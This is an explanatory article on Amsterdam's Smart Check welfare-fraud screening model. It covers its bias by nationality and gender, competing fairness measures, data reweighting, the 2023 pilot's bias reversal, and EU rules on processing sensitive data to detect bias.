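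The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The training data also differed greatly from ordinary applications, because more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

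The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or postcode, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

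### Four ways to count errors

The city had to choose which errors to equalize. The table shows four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people / people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
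| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people / flagged people | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch people by the first three measures but against Dutch people by the fourth. Non-Dutch people were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but flags on Dutch people were wrong more often.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The city can also calculate the false positive share without investigating the people whom the model did not flag. But this measure made the bias look smaller than the false positive rate did. The share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people as for Dutch people, while the rate was 1.7 times as high. The rates imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch people and 53% of the Dutch people were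 not worth investigating, so the wrongly flagged non-Dutch people came from a proportionally smaller pool.

The measures conflict because the groups differ in the proportion of people labeled worth investigating. A group's false positive share is its share flagged multiplied by its false discovery rate, so two groups that match on both have the same false positive share. A group's false positive rate is that share divided by the proportion of its people not worth investigating. When that proportion differs between the groups, their false positive rates differ too, so no model can equalize all of these measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

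Reducing bias by one definition does not always increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports argues that it does. If the city had randomly withdrawn 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch people, their false positive share would have matched the Dutch one. The gaps in the share flagged and the false positive rate would also have narrowed, and the false discovery rates would have stayed the same. However, the city would have missed more problems and had to use nationality in its decisions.

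It is also unclear which measure the law favours. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the records

The standard formula gives each training record the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations that are more common than expected therefore get a weight below 1, and rarer ones get a weight above 1.

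In an invented example, a city has 500 records of people with a non-Western nationality and 500 of people with a Western one. It has labelled 300 of the non-Western records and 200 of the Western ones as suspicious. Half of all records are non-Western and half are labelled suspicious, so if nationality and label were unrelated, 25% of records would be both. The actual share is 30%, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83.

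| Records | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, suspicious | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not suspicious | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, suspicious | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not suspicious | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

After reweighting, half of each group counts as suspicious. This makes proxies for nationality less useful, so it affects even a model that never receives nationality. Suppose 80% of the non-Western people and 20% of the Western people have several registered addresses, but within each group, having several addresses is unrelated to the label. In the original data, 56% of people with several addresses are labelled suspicious, compared with 44% of the others, so a model would learn to associate several addresses with suspicion. With the weights, both figures are 50%, and the feature no longer helps the model predict the label.

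A feature that predicts the label within each group would still predict it after reweighting, so a gap can remain if that feature is more common in one group. The formula also removes the link between group and label whether the link comes from label bias or from a real difference. Amsterdam wanted to equalize the false positive share, which the formula does not do directly.

Lighthouse Reports gives the direction of the city's weights but not their size, so Amsterdam may not have used exactly this formula. Among investigation-worthy cases, the city gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among the other cases. The formula would do the same if people with non-Western nationalities were labelled investigation-worthy more often.

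In tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, the city's chosen measure of fairness. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people grew substantially.

The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting the data to correct for nationality widened that gap. New weights can change how much any feature contributes to the score, so correcting a bias against one group can easily affect another. The city missed the wider gap because it did not include whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

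In an earlier study at the city, Goedhart compared several fairness algorithms in 2020 and concluded that they don't always work as promised, according to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*. How much they reduced predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August, but the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model did not reject anyone. If it flagged an application, one employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

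The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more and was hardly any better at finding cases worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality | Gender |
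|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The pilot result doesn't show that the model treated ethnic minorities better than other people. The city compared people by nationality, so a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counted as Dutch. The childcare scandal had harmed many people with this kind of background.

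### Why the bias may have reversed

The cut-off was probably too low. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will give scores that are too high for a population in which few are. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If 7% of live applications were suspicious and nothing else had changed, the true odds would be 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.10, which is a probability of only 9%. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of being suspicious. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the real figure could be different. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of false alarms, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why false alarms shifted from one group to another.

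The reweighting may have overcorrected. The weights reflected the link between nationality and the label in old investigations. If that link was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have favoured non-Dutch applicants too much. But the bias also switched from men to women, and the city had not reweighted the data by gender, so the reversal probably has at least one other cause, such as a change in who applied.

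Subjective labels are another possible explanation. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided the case did not need investigating. If they cleared women and Dutch people more readily, those groups would have had more false alarms whether a caseworker or a model had flagged them. This would fit the results for the caseworkers and the pilot. It does not fit the earlier test, in which staff found more false alarms among men and non-Dutch people, unless staff had changed how they judged cases.

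Some of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 of them. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been larger, which would make chance a less likely explanation, but Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error.

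The audit cannot show which explanation is right. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered each characteristic separately, so they could not reveal a bias against, for example, migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting could leave this kind of bias in place.

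The pilot also did not provide a clear comparison with caseworkers. According to Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Even so, outsiders know far more about Smart Check than about most such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use.

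### The city and the welfare recipients

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city had stopped too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. The city has promised a report on caseworker bias but has postponed it several times.

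The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others, had opposed the project long before the pilot. The city presented its plans in 2021, then used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's criticism. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's research website, Open Research Amsterdam, mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its call to end the experiment.

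Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, disagreed with Berkers about Smart Check but agreed that the old process was discriminatory too. Reweighting might have made Smart Check fairer than caseworkers, but it would not have addressed the council's objection that the city should not score every applicant to find a small number of frauds. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

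### Keeping sensitive data to detect bias

The city could reweight its records and detect the reversal only because it knew people's nationality and gender. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Gender, age and nationality are not on the list, although nationality can sometimes reveal ethnic origin. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* points out that such restrictions undermine bias-reduction methods that need complete demographic data.

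The EU tried to resolve this conflict in its AI Act of 2024. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict in detail. Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. Article 10(5) allowed these providers to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are generally high-risk, so a city that built a tool like Smart Check today would probably be covered.

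The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader rule, Article 4a. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A city that bought its screening tool from a company could therefore now use data on ethnic origin to test the tool, if the city met the conditions.

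Those conditions are much the same as before:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and applies strong security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
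- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The permission already applies, but the amendment postponed the Article 10 duties, including the duty to look for bias, until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems of this kind. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already use comply. Article 4a explicitly places no duty to check for bias on the organizations that gained the new permission.

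The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) criticized this approach while the amendment was still a proposal, arguing that lawmakers were making sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. It considered this especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities were less critical. In a joint opinion in January 2026, summarized by the National Law Review, they recommended that the law keep such processing strictly necessary, define its scope clearly and require robust safeguards. The final text still requires strict necessity, but organizations initially judge for themselves whether they meet that test.

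The deletion rule could also make a reversal like Amsterdam's harder to detect. After the 2022 tests, the city believed it had corrected the bias against migrants. If it had relied on ethnic origin data, it might have had to delete that data before the pilot began. Article 4a would probably let a city collect such data again to check new applicants, since it covers detecting bias as well as correcting it, but the city would have to show again that this was strictly necessary. The ban on sharing would still keep outside auditors from examining individual records, so they would have to rely on totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.
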